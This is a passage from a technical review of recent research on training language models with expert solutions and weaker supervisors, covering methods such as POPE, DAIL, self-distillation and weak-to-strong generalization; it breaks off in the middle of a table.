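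Two control tests support this result. Llama stayed at 30–35% when the examples had an empty chain of thought, or one filled with meaningless tokens to the same length, so extra length alone was not enough. But training on traces that showed the habits and reached wrong answers worked as well as training on correct ones. When the examples showed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened the more useful ones, checking and backtracking, and the others became less common.

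The experiment most relevant to human writing used ordinary web pages. In a sample of 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text, checking and backtracking were rare. The researchers picked out documents that showed these habits, had a model rewrite them as question, thought and answer, and continued Llama's training on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. After reinforcement learning, Llama again matched Qwen. Training on a control set, rewritten the same way from documents without these habits, brought little improvement.

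So a model can pick up habits from web text, at least after the text has been reworded. Du and colleagues never followed their fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and the experts' solutions might have looked better as a starting point for it than they did on their own.

Rewarding a habit just because good models have it is still risky. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) distinguishes behaviors that are frequent in reasoning models from those that correlate with correct answers, and recommends checking that a behavior correlates with correct answers before rewarding it. For example, student models copied DeepSeek-R1's habit of leaving approaches unfinished, and did worse as a result.

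### Switching on an ability or conveying one

These results have led many researchers to think that demonstrations mostly switch on abilities the model already has. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that if fine-tuning on 1,000 examples can bring a model level with o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, the examples can't have taught it to reason, only to write out reasoning it had picked up in pretraining.

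A good deal of evidence supports this. Twenty traces are too few to teach much mathematics, and traces with wrong answers work about as well as correct ones in some tests. The student model trained on GPT-4o's traces far outperformed GPT-4o. Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with the originals on olympiad problems, giving the originals several attempts and counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. One attempt by a fine-tuned model was as effective as 2 to 16 attempts by the original. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved under 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, gained little from the training. In the think-aloud study, a prompt that laid out the order of steps in successful traces raised the strongest models' accuracy on loosely defined problems by 9.7 percentage points without any training, but it made weaker models worse on average.

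*Continually self-improving AI* also says that no later training can bring out a capability that pretraining didn't supply. That doesn't follow from the evidence from 1,000 examples, which is about small amounts of imitation. AlphaGo Zero had no pretraining, yet it learned by reinforcement learning to beat every earlier program.

Studies of models' internal states give a more mixed picture. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a direction in a base model's internal activity that is linked to backtracking. Adding it to the activity of the corresponding reasoning model makes that model backtrack more, but adding it to the base model does not have this effect. The base model seems to have something useful for backtracking but not to use it that way. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that training teaches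 a model when to use reasoning skills it already has. In its test, a base model writes the text, and a classifier taken from a reasoning model decides when to push it toward a particular behavior. But the researchers fitted those pushes to the reasoning model's next words, so the pushes could carry some of what that model had learned.

The alternative is that demonstrations convey methods. The Countdown experiments are the best evidence for this here, because Llama stayed stuck under reinforcement learning until examples supplied habits it seemed to lack. But Llama did show those habits occasionally, and "already present" is hard to define for a system that gives every possible text some probability. If an example makes a model check its work every time, it is plausibly eliciting an existing habit when the model already did so in one attempt out of ten, but for practical purposes the model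 has learned something new if it would otherwise have done so once in a billion attempts. Most of the evidence above is closer to the first case. Yu and colleagues' survey describes fine-tuning on long traces as both "eliciting and enhancing" reasoning, which is probably right but leaves open how much of each occurs.

Neither view fully explains why the experts' text failed. If any sensible example of exploring and checking could switch on the student's reasoning, version 1 should have done it. If the student learned methods from the text, 50 good solutions should have helped at least a little. The most likely explanation is that the student has to see long, coherent reasoning in a form it can already more or less continue, and the experts' text was too far from that.

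The two views lead to different expectations when the model is stronger than the experts it learns from. A modern reasoning model already checks its work and changes approach, so training on an expert's full thinking would bring out little that the model doesn't already do. The training could still teach it a method it lacks. None of these experiments tested that properly, because the reasoning model that wrote the successful traces could already solve all of the training problems.

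## Expert solutions to problems a reasoning model cannot solve

Expert solutions can help most with problems the model can't solve at all. The model learns nothing from these problems through reinforcement learning, and the solutions contain steps it doesn't find by itself. But fine-tuning a reasoning model on expert solutions tends to make it worse, so in 2026 several research groups looked for ways to use the solutions without having the model imitate the experts' text.

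### Why reinforcement learning stalls

Most of these groups start from the form of reinforcement learning described in the first section, which weights each attempt by its advantage, meaning its score minus the average score for the same problem. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is 0.875 and each failure's is −0.125. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change.

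Models often fail every attempt at a problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail eight in a row 99% of the time. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report in *POPE* that a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved fewer than half of the problems in a commonly used training set, even with 32 attempts at each.

Qu and colleagues first tried remedies that need no expert. Rewarding the model for less predictable word choices made its text increasingly random without solving more problems. Rewarding pass@k instead of pass@1 didn't help either, because a model with no chance of succeeding in one attempt has no chance in k attempts. Adding easy problems lowered the success rate on hard ones. After reinforcement learning on hard problems alone, the model solved 13.6% of them per attempt. With an equal number of easy problems mixed in, it solved 8.2%, and with 1,000 easy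 problems only 2.2%. They attribute this decline to "ray interference", in which training tends to keep improving the model on problems where it already earns rewards.

The 13.6% was possible because the model could already solve many of these "hard" problems, though very rarely, and a few lucky successes were enough for learning to begin. To select problems on which reinforcement learning can't start, Qu and colleagues had kept only those that the model failed in all of 128 attempts. When they tested the untrained model again, though, it solved 0.57% of them per attempt. A problem with exactly that success rate has a 48% chance of going unsolved through 128 attempts.

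### What direct imitation does

Qu and colleagues compared several ways of training on these problems. They tested the models without hints, and all scores are pass@1.

| Training on the hard problems | Hard problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Fine-tuning on full solutions | 2.0% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning on a solution's opening plus the model's own correct completion | 5.1% | 38.1% | 30.1% |
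| Reinforcement learning alone | 13.6% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with hints (POPE) | 15.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |

Fine-tuning on full solutions taught the model very little about the problems and lowered its AIME score by 14 percentage points. Starting from the same solutions but letting the model finish them did less harm but still worked much worse than reinforcement learning without any solutions.

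Qu and colleagues attribute the damage to memorization and lost exploration. If the model goes through the solutions many times, it memorizes them, and its attempts at other problems become too similar to one another. Reinforcement learning needs varied attempts, because the rare correct attempt on a hard problem is unlike the model's usual ones. Stopping the fine-tuning early to prevent this leaves the model between two styles, unable to write reliably in either. When they applied reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, the model's choices stayed narrow throughout, and it solved barely more of the hard problems than with reinforcement learning alone.

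(The paper is ambiguous about whether the two fine-tuned models in the table also had reinforcement learning afterward. If they did, the damage lasted through it. If they didn't, the comparison with the last two rows is unfair to them, but the drop below the untrained model on AIME remains.)

*Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) provides separate evidence of memorization. The researchers fine-tuned another small model on expert solutions to contest problems. It then did very well on those problems but worse on new ones than it had before fine-tuning.

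Polished solutions may also do harm because they express no doubt. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), two base models were told to solve problems without voicing uncertainty, and each was then trained on 800 of its own correct traces. Accuracy fell from 13.3% to 6.7% for one and from 16.7% to 3.3% for the other. These scores look like fractions of a 30-problem test, so the losses may amount to only two and four problems. But an unfamiliar human style can't be the cause, because the models wrote the training text themselves. Expert solutions also express no doubt, and their style is unfamiliar to the model.

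### POPE: using the opening of a solution as a hint

POPE (Privileged On-Policy Exploration) gives the model part of an expert's solution as a hint, but does not train it to imitate that text. To choose each hint, Qu and colleagues cut the solution at evenly spaced points and, before training, had the model continue from each opening. They kept the shortest opening that led to at least one correct answer. If none did, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.

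Half of the training prompts contain a problem, the opening of an expert solution as a hint, and an instruction to study this partial solution and complete it. The other half contain the same problems without the hint. Training is otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning, with eight attempts per prompt. The update uses only what the model writes after the hint.

The identity n² + 5 = (n + 3)(n − 3) + 14 would be a useful opening for the exercise from the first section. A weak model that fails the exercise may well finish it from there, and training will make it better at doing so. Without the hint, the model still has to derive that n + 3 must divide 14, but it can use any method, including long division, and it will have learned how to continue from that point.

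Qu and colleagues think practice with hints helps a model solve problems without them because reasoning models go back over earlier steps. While working from a hint, the model often restates the problem, checks the given steps and tries other approaches, so its successful attempts include situations it could also reach without the hint.

They tested this by changing the instruction so that the model had to continue from the next step without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning anything in the hint. The model trained with the new instruction solved more problems with hints than the model trained with the original, but fewer without them. On an inequality problem without hints, the model trained with the original instruction used several ideas from the expert's opening, while the other took an unrelated approach and got less far.

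The result supports their explanation but also suggests a simpler one. A model allowed to restate the hint will often put the expert's idea into its own words, and training reinforces that restatement when the attempt earns a reward. So POPE may teach some of the expert's content after all, in the model's wording. That would fit the earlier finding that reworded human solutions make better training data than the originals.

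The benefit of the hints depends on what else is in the training data. In reinforcement learning on hard problems alone, adding hints raised pass@1 on those problems only from 13.6% to 15.5%, but raised pass@16 from 32.9% to 42.5%. The model had trained on these problems. On new problems, the gain was about one question out of 30 on AIME and two on HMMT. Hints helped most when the data also contained 1,000 easy problems, raising pass@1 on the hard ones from 2.2% to 14.0%. On AIME, however, the model trained on this mixture with hints scored 62.0%, and the one trained without them scored 61.9%. The easy problems, which included no human help, thus raised the AIME score far more than the hints did.

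People did not write all of the solutions. Qu and colleagues print one that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated. Another, labelled as human, is for a problem that involves finding the smallest set of numbers with a certain property. Its claims that suitable numbers exist and that smaller sets will fail both appear without proof. A hint from a poor solution may still be useful if it points in the right direction, but these examples make POPE weaker evidence about expert writing than its description suggests.

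Qu and colleagues also expect POPE to fail on problems that require knowledge the model doesn't have. They suggest that the model may then have to learn directly from the solution's text.

### DAIL: filling in what the expert left out

Mendes and colleagues train on the content of whole solutions after extensive rewriting, a method called Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL). They argue that on very difficult problems a model may not produce even a partly correct line of reasoning, so it needs the complete argument in a form it can follow.

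The researchers think direct imitation fails mainly because experts skip steps that a human reader can supply. In one geometry solution, the expert assumes without proof that an angle is acute, and the rewritten version proves it. A model trained on the original may learn to skip such steps even when it can't justify them.

DAIL rewrites expert solutions using two copies of the same model. One copy has only the problem in its prompt, and the other, the informed copy, also has the expert solution. For an ordinary chat model, asking the informed copy to write out the reasoning as if solving the problem for the first time was enough. Reasoning models were harder to work with because the informed copy kept referring to the expert solution and corrected itself less often than usual.

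For these models, the unaided copy proposes each token. The token stays if the informed copy gives it a probability of at least 0.8. Otherwise, the informed copy generates a replacement. The aim is to follow the expert's argument while keeping the model's natural way of reasoning.

As described, though, this rule gives the unaided copy little influence. It accepts the unaided copy's proposed token only if the informed copy gives that token a probability of at least 0.8, in which case the informed copy would probably have written it anyway. Suppose the informed copy gives a word a probability of 0.9 and the unaided copy gives it 0.5. The word then appears with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, which is further from the unaided copy's 0.5 than if the informed copy had written alone. Joint writing still improved results for Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, but slightly lowered them for the chat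 model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The rewritten solutions have a flaw of their own. A copy that knows where the argument is going can write "clearly, the remainder is 14" without doing the division. Mendes and colleagues call this a rationalization shortcut, and try to remove it with a contrastive loss. They add a third copy of the model that sees only a list of numbers and expressions from the solution, such as 14, 7 and 4, with the reasoning between them removed. This copy has to jump from one result to the next, so it favors the kind of text they want to avoid. At each token, the loss is

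$$\ell = D(M_\theta \,\|\, M_T) - \gamma\, D(M_\theta \,\|\, M_N), \qquad D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

where M_θ is the model in training, M_T the informed copy and M_N the copy that sees only results. D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are the same. The first term pulls the model toward the informed copy, and the second pushes it away from the other one, with a strength γ of 0.1.

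For example, suppose the next phrase is either "dividing, we get" or "clearly". The informed copy gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the results-only copy gives them 10% and 90%. The loss is then lowest when the trained model gives "dividing, we get" a probability of about 67%, slightly above the informed copy's 60%. The measured effect of this correction was also small. On BeyondAIME, a test of 100 hard contest problems, the model solved 46 problems at least once in 128 attempts after training with the full loss, 44 after training with the first term alone, and 41 before training.

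### What DAIL gained

Mendes and colleagues assembled two sets of human solutions. One has 417 AIME problems from 1985 to 2023 that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to solve in 32 attempts, with solutions by members of the Art of Problem Solving community. The other has 669 olympiad proof problems with solutions from the website of Evan Chen, who coaches the US olympiad team. Reinforcement learning that checks final answers can't use the proofs.

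Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the AIME set gave these results:

| Test | Untrained, pass@1 | DAIL, pass@1 | Untrained, pass@128 | DAIL, pass@128 | Reinforcement learning on the same problems, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-AnswerBench | 6.8% | 6.4% | 33.5% | 37.8% | 32.8% |
| BeyondAIME | 4.1% | 4.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% | 40.0% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.8% | 8.8% | 51.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |

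The paper reports relative gains of up to 31% in pass@128. The largest relative gain in this table is 22%, so the 31% must come from the runs with Qwen3.

With a single attempt, the trained model did no better than before training, and it did slightly worse on two of the tests. Its advantage appeared at around four to eight attempts and grew with more. So DAIL made the model more likely to find a correct solution over several attempts, but not in any single one. This is useful if a program can check the answers or if further training can build on the new successes, but it does little for someone who asks a question only once.

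Some of the extra successes may be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guesses more widely will get more of them right in 128 attempts without reasoning any better. The relative gain was about half as large on BeyondAIME, where answers have no such limit. That is consistent with some lucky guessing, but a gain of five problems out of 100 is hard to explain by guessing alone.

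Other uses of the same problems failed. Fine-tuning directly on the expert solutions made the model worse than no training. An older method called STaR rationalization, which gives the model only the final answer and has it write a justification to learn from, also made it worse. The model couldn't reconstruct a valid argument from a number, so the experts' intermediate steps added something beyond the answers. Reinforcement learning with short, general hints also lowered pass@128 on all three tests. Mendes and colleagues attribute this to the model's growing dependence on the hints, which POPE tries to prevent by including the same problems without hints.

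The paper also compares DAIL with ordinary reinforcement learning on more than 40,000 problems. On AIME, reinforcement learning had the best pass@1 of any method, 12.0%, but the worst pass@128, 41.7%.

Mendes and colleagues used the olympiad proofs to train two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. After training, the models solved roughly as many problems as before with half as many tokens. The researchers think the experts' direct arguments taught the models to wander less. But they cut off every training trace after 256 tokens, because producing full traces would have taken too long, so the models learned mainly how to begin a solution. The tests also limited the models to at most 4,096 tokens, while such models may write tens of thousands without a limit. A better start matters most when tokens are limited, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain without the limit.

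DAIL needs a model that is already fairly capable. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is much weaker at mathematics, gained nothing on BeyondAIME. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces improved from 45 to 57 problems solved, so ability, not model family, seems to explain the difference. Outside mathematics, DAIL helped on mazes and other puzzles but left the overall score on difficult health questions unchanged, even though the informed copy was given both the expert's answer and the grading criteria.

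### Judging the model's own attempts

An informed copy can also act as a judge. In Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues' *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the model writes an answer unaided, and a copy with a demonstration in its prompt evaluates each token. The reward for token t is

$$r_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where c is the demonstration and y_{<t} is the text so far. A token that becomes more likely once the model has seen the demonstration earns a positive reward. LeAct, by Yang and colleagues, used a similar difference to score explanations of an expert's actions. Because the model learns only from text it wrote, this is on-policy learning from off-policy examples.

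Self-distillation prevented the damage from imitation in one experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, who trained a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical examples that contained no written reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning shortened the model's answers by about 30% and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation kept the answers nearly as long as before and raised accuracy to 43.7%. The method depends on how well a model can use an example in its prompt. On science questions, it did worse than fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but it did 4 points better with a 7-billion-parameter model and 7 points better with a 14-billion-parameter model.

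Shenfeld and colleagues avoided mathematics and programming because developers had already trained the models on both. They also found it hard to turn an ordinary model into one that reasons at length, so the method seems better at adding to a model's existing behavior than at replacing it.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced a closely related training method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization. (In the Epoch AI test described in the first section, the methods that the two models invented fell short of this one.) The informed copy sees error messages or one of the model's own successful attempts instead of a human demonstration. On a set of programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with reinforcement learning. Much of the benefit of an informed judge is therefore available without an expert, if the task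 gives useful feedback.

In mathematics, a copy of the model that has been shown the answer can be a bad teacher. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), Kim, Luo and colleagues had a small reasoning model solve 100 problems with different amounts of help. They counted how often it used ten words that signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

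| What the model saw | Correct | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 183 |
| A polished solution | 78% | 12,036 | 160 |
| A full solution, including the reasoning trace | 98% | 1,873 | 9 |

When the model could see the full trace, it had no uncertainty to resolve, and its answers showed no search. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of this kind, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. Training on 800 correct answers that the model had written without help lowered the score only to 51.0%. Using the copy that saw the trace as a judge also lowered the AIME score, by about 40%.

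All the solutions in this study came from models, but the one in the middle row is closest to a human expert's solution, since it contains the result of the thinking without the thinking itself. It more than doubled the success rate and preserved most of the doubt. Terseness makes expert solutions poor texts to imitate, but it may be an advantage here. Still, self-distillation with only the polished solution in view left the model below its original AIME score.

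Self-distillation may also be slow on problems far beyond the model. Mendes and colleagues tried a version of DAIL that trained on the model's own unaided attempts, and the loss fell extremely slowly. They suspect the problems were too hard. If an attempt goes wrong in its first lines, the informed copy judges the remaining steps of an argument that can't succeed.

### Giving help only after failure

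Later methods adjust the amount of expert help according to the model's success. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) divides each solution into equal parts. The model first attempts every problem without help. Whenever all its attempts at a problem fail, it gets one more part of the solution in the next round, and whenever it succeeds, it gets one part fewer.

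The model also writes new answers with the expert's help in its prompt. An answer enters the training data only if it scores higher than every unaided attempt at the same problem. The model then learns to produce that answer from the problem alone, so it never trains on the expert's text and doesn't learn to rely on a hint.

A small simulation shows why the filter matters. Phan and colleagues invented problems that require a series of choices. Eight kinds were hard, and they gave the learner reference solutions that were systematically wrong about three of those. Reinforcement learning alone solved none of the hard test problems. Imitating the references solved 12.8%, because the learner copied their errors. Phan and colleagues' method solved 99.5%, after accepting only about seven answers per run that the learner had produced with help. Without the filter, the method did as badly as imitation.

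So a learner can benefit from a flawed author without picking up the flaws, at least when a program can recognize correct answers. The simulation favored this result because the same few choices came up in many problems, so one success could help with all of them. A filter that checks only final answers would also let through bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

On real mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 26.8% over four tests with this method, compared with 19.7% with reinforcement learning and 21.8% with the best earlier method that uses hints. But the hints printed in the paper are short prompts, such as advice to think about combinations and constraints, and contain little of what an expert would have to supply.

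Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When All Rollouts Fail*, object to methods like POPE on the ground that a model may learn to continue from places it can't reach alone. Their alternative, PICO, is close to DAIL's joint writing but leaves more of the decision to the unaided model. It starts only when all eight attempts have failed. At each step, the unaided model and an informed model each draw up a shortlist of likely tokens. PICO keeps the tokens on both lists and chooses among them in proportion to the unaided model's probabilities:

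$$\mu(v) = \frac{p(v)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{u \in F} p(u)$$

where p is the unaided model's probability and F is the set of tokens on both lists. Suppose the unaided model gives "factor" 60%, "divide" 30% and "try" 10%, and the informed model's list has only the last two. Then Z is 0.4, and PICO writes "divide" 75% of the time and "try" 25%. A small Z means that the expert's solution is forcing the model far from what it would have written, so PICO lengthens the informed model's list until Z reaches a set minimum.

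Joint writing produced a correct attempt in up to 80% of the groups where every unaided attempt had failed, and Wang and colleagues report that it worked better than POPE-like hints or direct imitation. However, the informed model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, while the main students were base models, so some of the students' gains may have come from a better-trained model rather than from the experts.

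*RASFT* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to ordinary fine-tuning. It trains the model on the expert's solution together with the model's own correct attempts, and gives the expert's text more weight the more often the model fails. Adjusting the weight this way raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 25.5% to 27.7%, so it helped to imitate the expert less where the model already succeeded.

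RASFT also multiplies the loss on each token by the probability the model gives it, so a token with probability 0.01 counts a hundredth as much as in ordinary fine-tuning. This protects the model from unfamiliar text, but it must also reduce how much the model learns from the surprising lines that contain what it lacks, such as the opening identity in the polished solution.

### Small models and problems chosen for the expert's lead

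The largest model in any of these experiments has 14 billion parameters, and most have between 3 and 8 billion. These models are far weaker than the systems that scored 42 points at the 2026 olympiad. It is hard to tell from the results whether the methods would work better or worse for a much stronger model. The gains from DAIL and from Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation grew with model size, but RASFT's lead in mathematics over the best rival method shrank from 2.7 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.3 at 7 billion.

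Both trends make sense. A larger model is better at using a solution in its prompt, which helps any method that relies on an informed copy, but it also has less to learn from a given solution. The second effect may well be larger for a frontier model, since experts can solve few contest problems that it can't.

Small models can also learn from stronger models. Mendes and colleagues compared DAIL with training on traces by Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, using the same number of tokens per example. DAIL did slightly better (18% to 15%) when the trained model had only 512 tokens to reason in, and worse (49% to 55%) when it had 4,096. Human solutions were therefore roughly as good as those of a stronger model. They are irreplaceable only when no stronger model exists, and none of these experiments covered that case.

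DAIL is also the clearest test of human writing among them. Some of POPE's solutions came from Gemini, and RASFT's programming examples come from KodCode-V1-SFT-R1, a collection whose name suggests that DeepSeek-R1 wrote them. In this literature, an "expert" solution is often just one that the model being trained didn't write.

Most of the researchers picked problems that the model failed and for which someone had a solution. Whoever wrote the solution had done better than the model on that problem, regardless of which was more capable overall. The experiments are good evidence that a model can learn from an author who has a solution it couldn't find, but they don't test whether it would gain anything from an author who does worse than it on the problem.

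## Strong models trained on weaker supervisors' answers

It is hard to study how a model learns from human supervisors it already outperforms, because measuring the result requires correct answers, which may not be available for problems that people can't solve. In 2023, a team at OpenAI avoided this difficulty by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. The small model supplied answers without any reasoning, so the experiments show what a strong model gains from answers alone when some of them are wrong.

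### A small model in place of a person

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used base models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about ten million. For each task, they fine-tuned a small model on true answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of the larger model on true answers and used its score as the ceiling for the model trained on the small model's labels.

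Their measure of success is performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 80%, the student has recovered 20 of 30 points, or two thirds of the gap. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

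| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of two-choice questions on language, ethics and common sense | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles (find the best move) | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the gap in size was small | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
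| Predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the preferences |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. Burns and colleagues think this is because a strong base model already knows how to do most of these tasks, so the labels only have to indicate which task to do. The results were worst on the third task, which is closest to how developers use human judgments. Developers train a reward model to predict people's preferences, then use its scores in reinforcement learning.

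The confidence method adds a second term to the loss, which rewards the student for assigning high probability to its own answer even when the label disagrees. If the student predicts "true", the supervisor's label is "false", and the two terms have equal weight, the student in effect trains on a label halfway between "true" and "false", so the supervisor's mistake affects it less. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median PGR on the two-choice questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made smaller students slightly worse, presumably because their own answers were less likely to be correct.

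Without the extra term, students often agreed with the supervisor on a larger share of questions than it had answered correctly, so they must have copied some of its errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 points on the two-choice questions, but finding that moment requires knowing the true answers.

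Part of the damage seems to have been limited to the model's answers. On a subset of the questions, a simple classifier trained on true answers to read the base model's internal state was right 72% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 78% when the base model was first fine-tuned on weak labels, so even flawed labels had made the right answer easier to read from the model's internal state. Full fine-tuning on true answers gave 82%. Similarly, the chess model Maia-2 internally represented threats that its moves did not address.

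### When disagreement measures the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a bound on how far a student must improve on its supervisor:

$$d(f_s, f^*) \le d(f_w, f^*) - d(f_s, f_w)$$

Here f_s is the trained student, f_w the supervisor, f* the truth, and d the average squared difference between two sets of numerical answers. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the student still differs from the supervisor by 0.10 after training, the student's error is at most 0.20.

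For example, a teacher might take marks off essays for bad handwriting, while the student model trained on those grades sees only typed copies. The student can't learn to penalize handwriting, so it avoids that part of the teacher's error and grades more accurately. If handwriting accounts for 0.10 of the teacher's 0.30 error and is unrelated to the text, the student's error is 0.20.

The proof uses a version of Pythagoras's theorem. It treats the ways of grading that the student could learn as points in a region of space, with the truth inside the region and the teacher outside. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest to the teacher. If the region is convex, meaning that the average of any two points in it is also in it, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from the teacher to the truth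 is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each.

The theorem requires that the student can represent the truth, that its possible answers form a convex set, and that training finds the best fit to the supervisor over all possible examples. Retraining only a network's last layer satisfies the convexity condition, but retraining the whole network generally doesn't. If the student can only get within ε of the truth, the bound gains an error term proportional to √ε. With ε = 0.01, that term is around 0.1, enough to cancel the whole gain in the example. A limited number of labels adds further error terms. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, with another error term when the student's possible answers don't form a convex set.

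Without such conditions, disagreement doesn't show whether the student or the supervisor is right. If a supervisor answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the student disagrees with it on 10% of them, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. If the student can reproduce the supervisor's answers perfectly, the two never disagree and the theorem guarantees no gain. A language model trained on a lot of human writing can probably represent most of the mistakes people make, so the theorem guarantees a smaller gain.

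### Pretraining and the number of labels

Charikar and colleagues assume that the student starts with a good internal representation of the task. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ask where that representation comes from. In their mathematical model, a task is a direction in a high-dimensional space. A network that starts from a random direction learns almost nothing, even from correct answers, and ends up worse than the weak supervisor. Pretraining can put the network close enough to the right direction for training on weak labels to move it closer. The gains then level off because the supervisor's bias counteracts them.

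The proof guarantees success only within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the right direction, depending on the details of the network, though in simulations the method worked from as far as 50 degrees away. In the paper's tests on hundreds of versions of the Pythia and OLMo language models, saved at different stages of pretraining, the models began to outperform weak supervisors only after a certain amount of pretraining, and the change was fairly abrupt.

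*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) studies a two-layer network that has narrowed a task down to a small set of directions during pretraining but hasn't found the right one. Awano and Suzuki prove that labels from a weak specialist are enough for the network to find it without losing what it knows about other tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning on exact labels makes the network forget related tasks. But training with the weak specialist also uses examples from the network's own distribution, while ordinary fine-tuning uses examples spread evenly in all directions. Part of the advantage may therefore come from training on familiar examples, as with the on-policy methods described earlier, rather than from the weak labels.

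More weak labels can also do harm. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student with the same capacity as its teacher, trained until it fits every label. The student can still beat the teacher, but in many cases only if the number of labels is in a middle range, because it learns too little of the task from too few labels and picks up the teacher's noise from too many. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of distillation in language models that found the same pattern.

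The length of training has a similar effect. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025), a student with plenty of data corrects the supervisor's labels early on, then loses nearly all of its advantage if it trains until it fits them perfectly. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes that a strong student should avoid training too much on weak labels. These results are about simple networks, but they agree with what Burns and colleagues saw in GPT-4-family models. A developer with a million answers from people weaker than the model might do better to use only some of them, or to stop training early.

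### Which errors a student inherits

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that the most accurate supervisor available can be the wrong choice, because a supervisor's value depends on how much of its error the student can absorb.

They describe two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The essay example shows how this could happen. Suppose the teacher's error of 5 consists of 4 from handwriting and 1 from a dislike of long words, and the student has an unavoidable error of 2 because it can't represent good grading exactly. The student inherits only the error from the dislike of long words, so its total is 3. If handwriting instead accounted for 1 and the dislike of long words for 4, the student's total would be 6, worse than its teacher's.

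Li and Cai then prove that no amount of unlabelled data can show which supervisor to use. They construct two possible worlds that differ only in which answers are correct. Each supervisor gives the same answers in both worlds, and the trained students are also the same, so telling the worlds apart requires some correct answers. Yet a student trained on the first supervisor's answers is worse than that supervisor in one world and much better in the other.

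A few reliable labels may be enough, though. The number needed to decide how to weight several supervisors depends on how many distinct supervisors there are, not on how complex the student is. The proofs cover only students whose answers depend linearly on the labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model. Still, they suggest that instead of labelling thousands of examples, an expert with limited time could carefully check a few dozen answers to find out which cheaper supervisors the model should learn from.

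### Choosing which answers to trust

A developer who can tell which of a supervisor's answers are right can discard the rest. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), a small network uses the supervisor's internal state at the end of an answer to estimate the chance that the answer is correct. The network learns from questions with known answers, such as a general-knowledge test. Uzunoğlu and colleagues then apply it to other tests in the same format, keep the answers it rates most likely to be correct, and train the student on those.

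| Student and test | Supervisor | Student before training | Randomly chosen weak answers | Trusted weak answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
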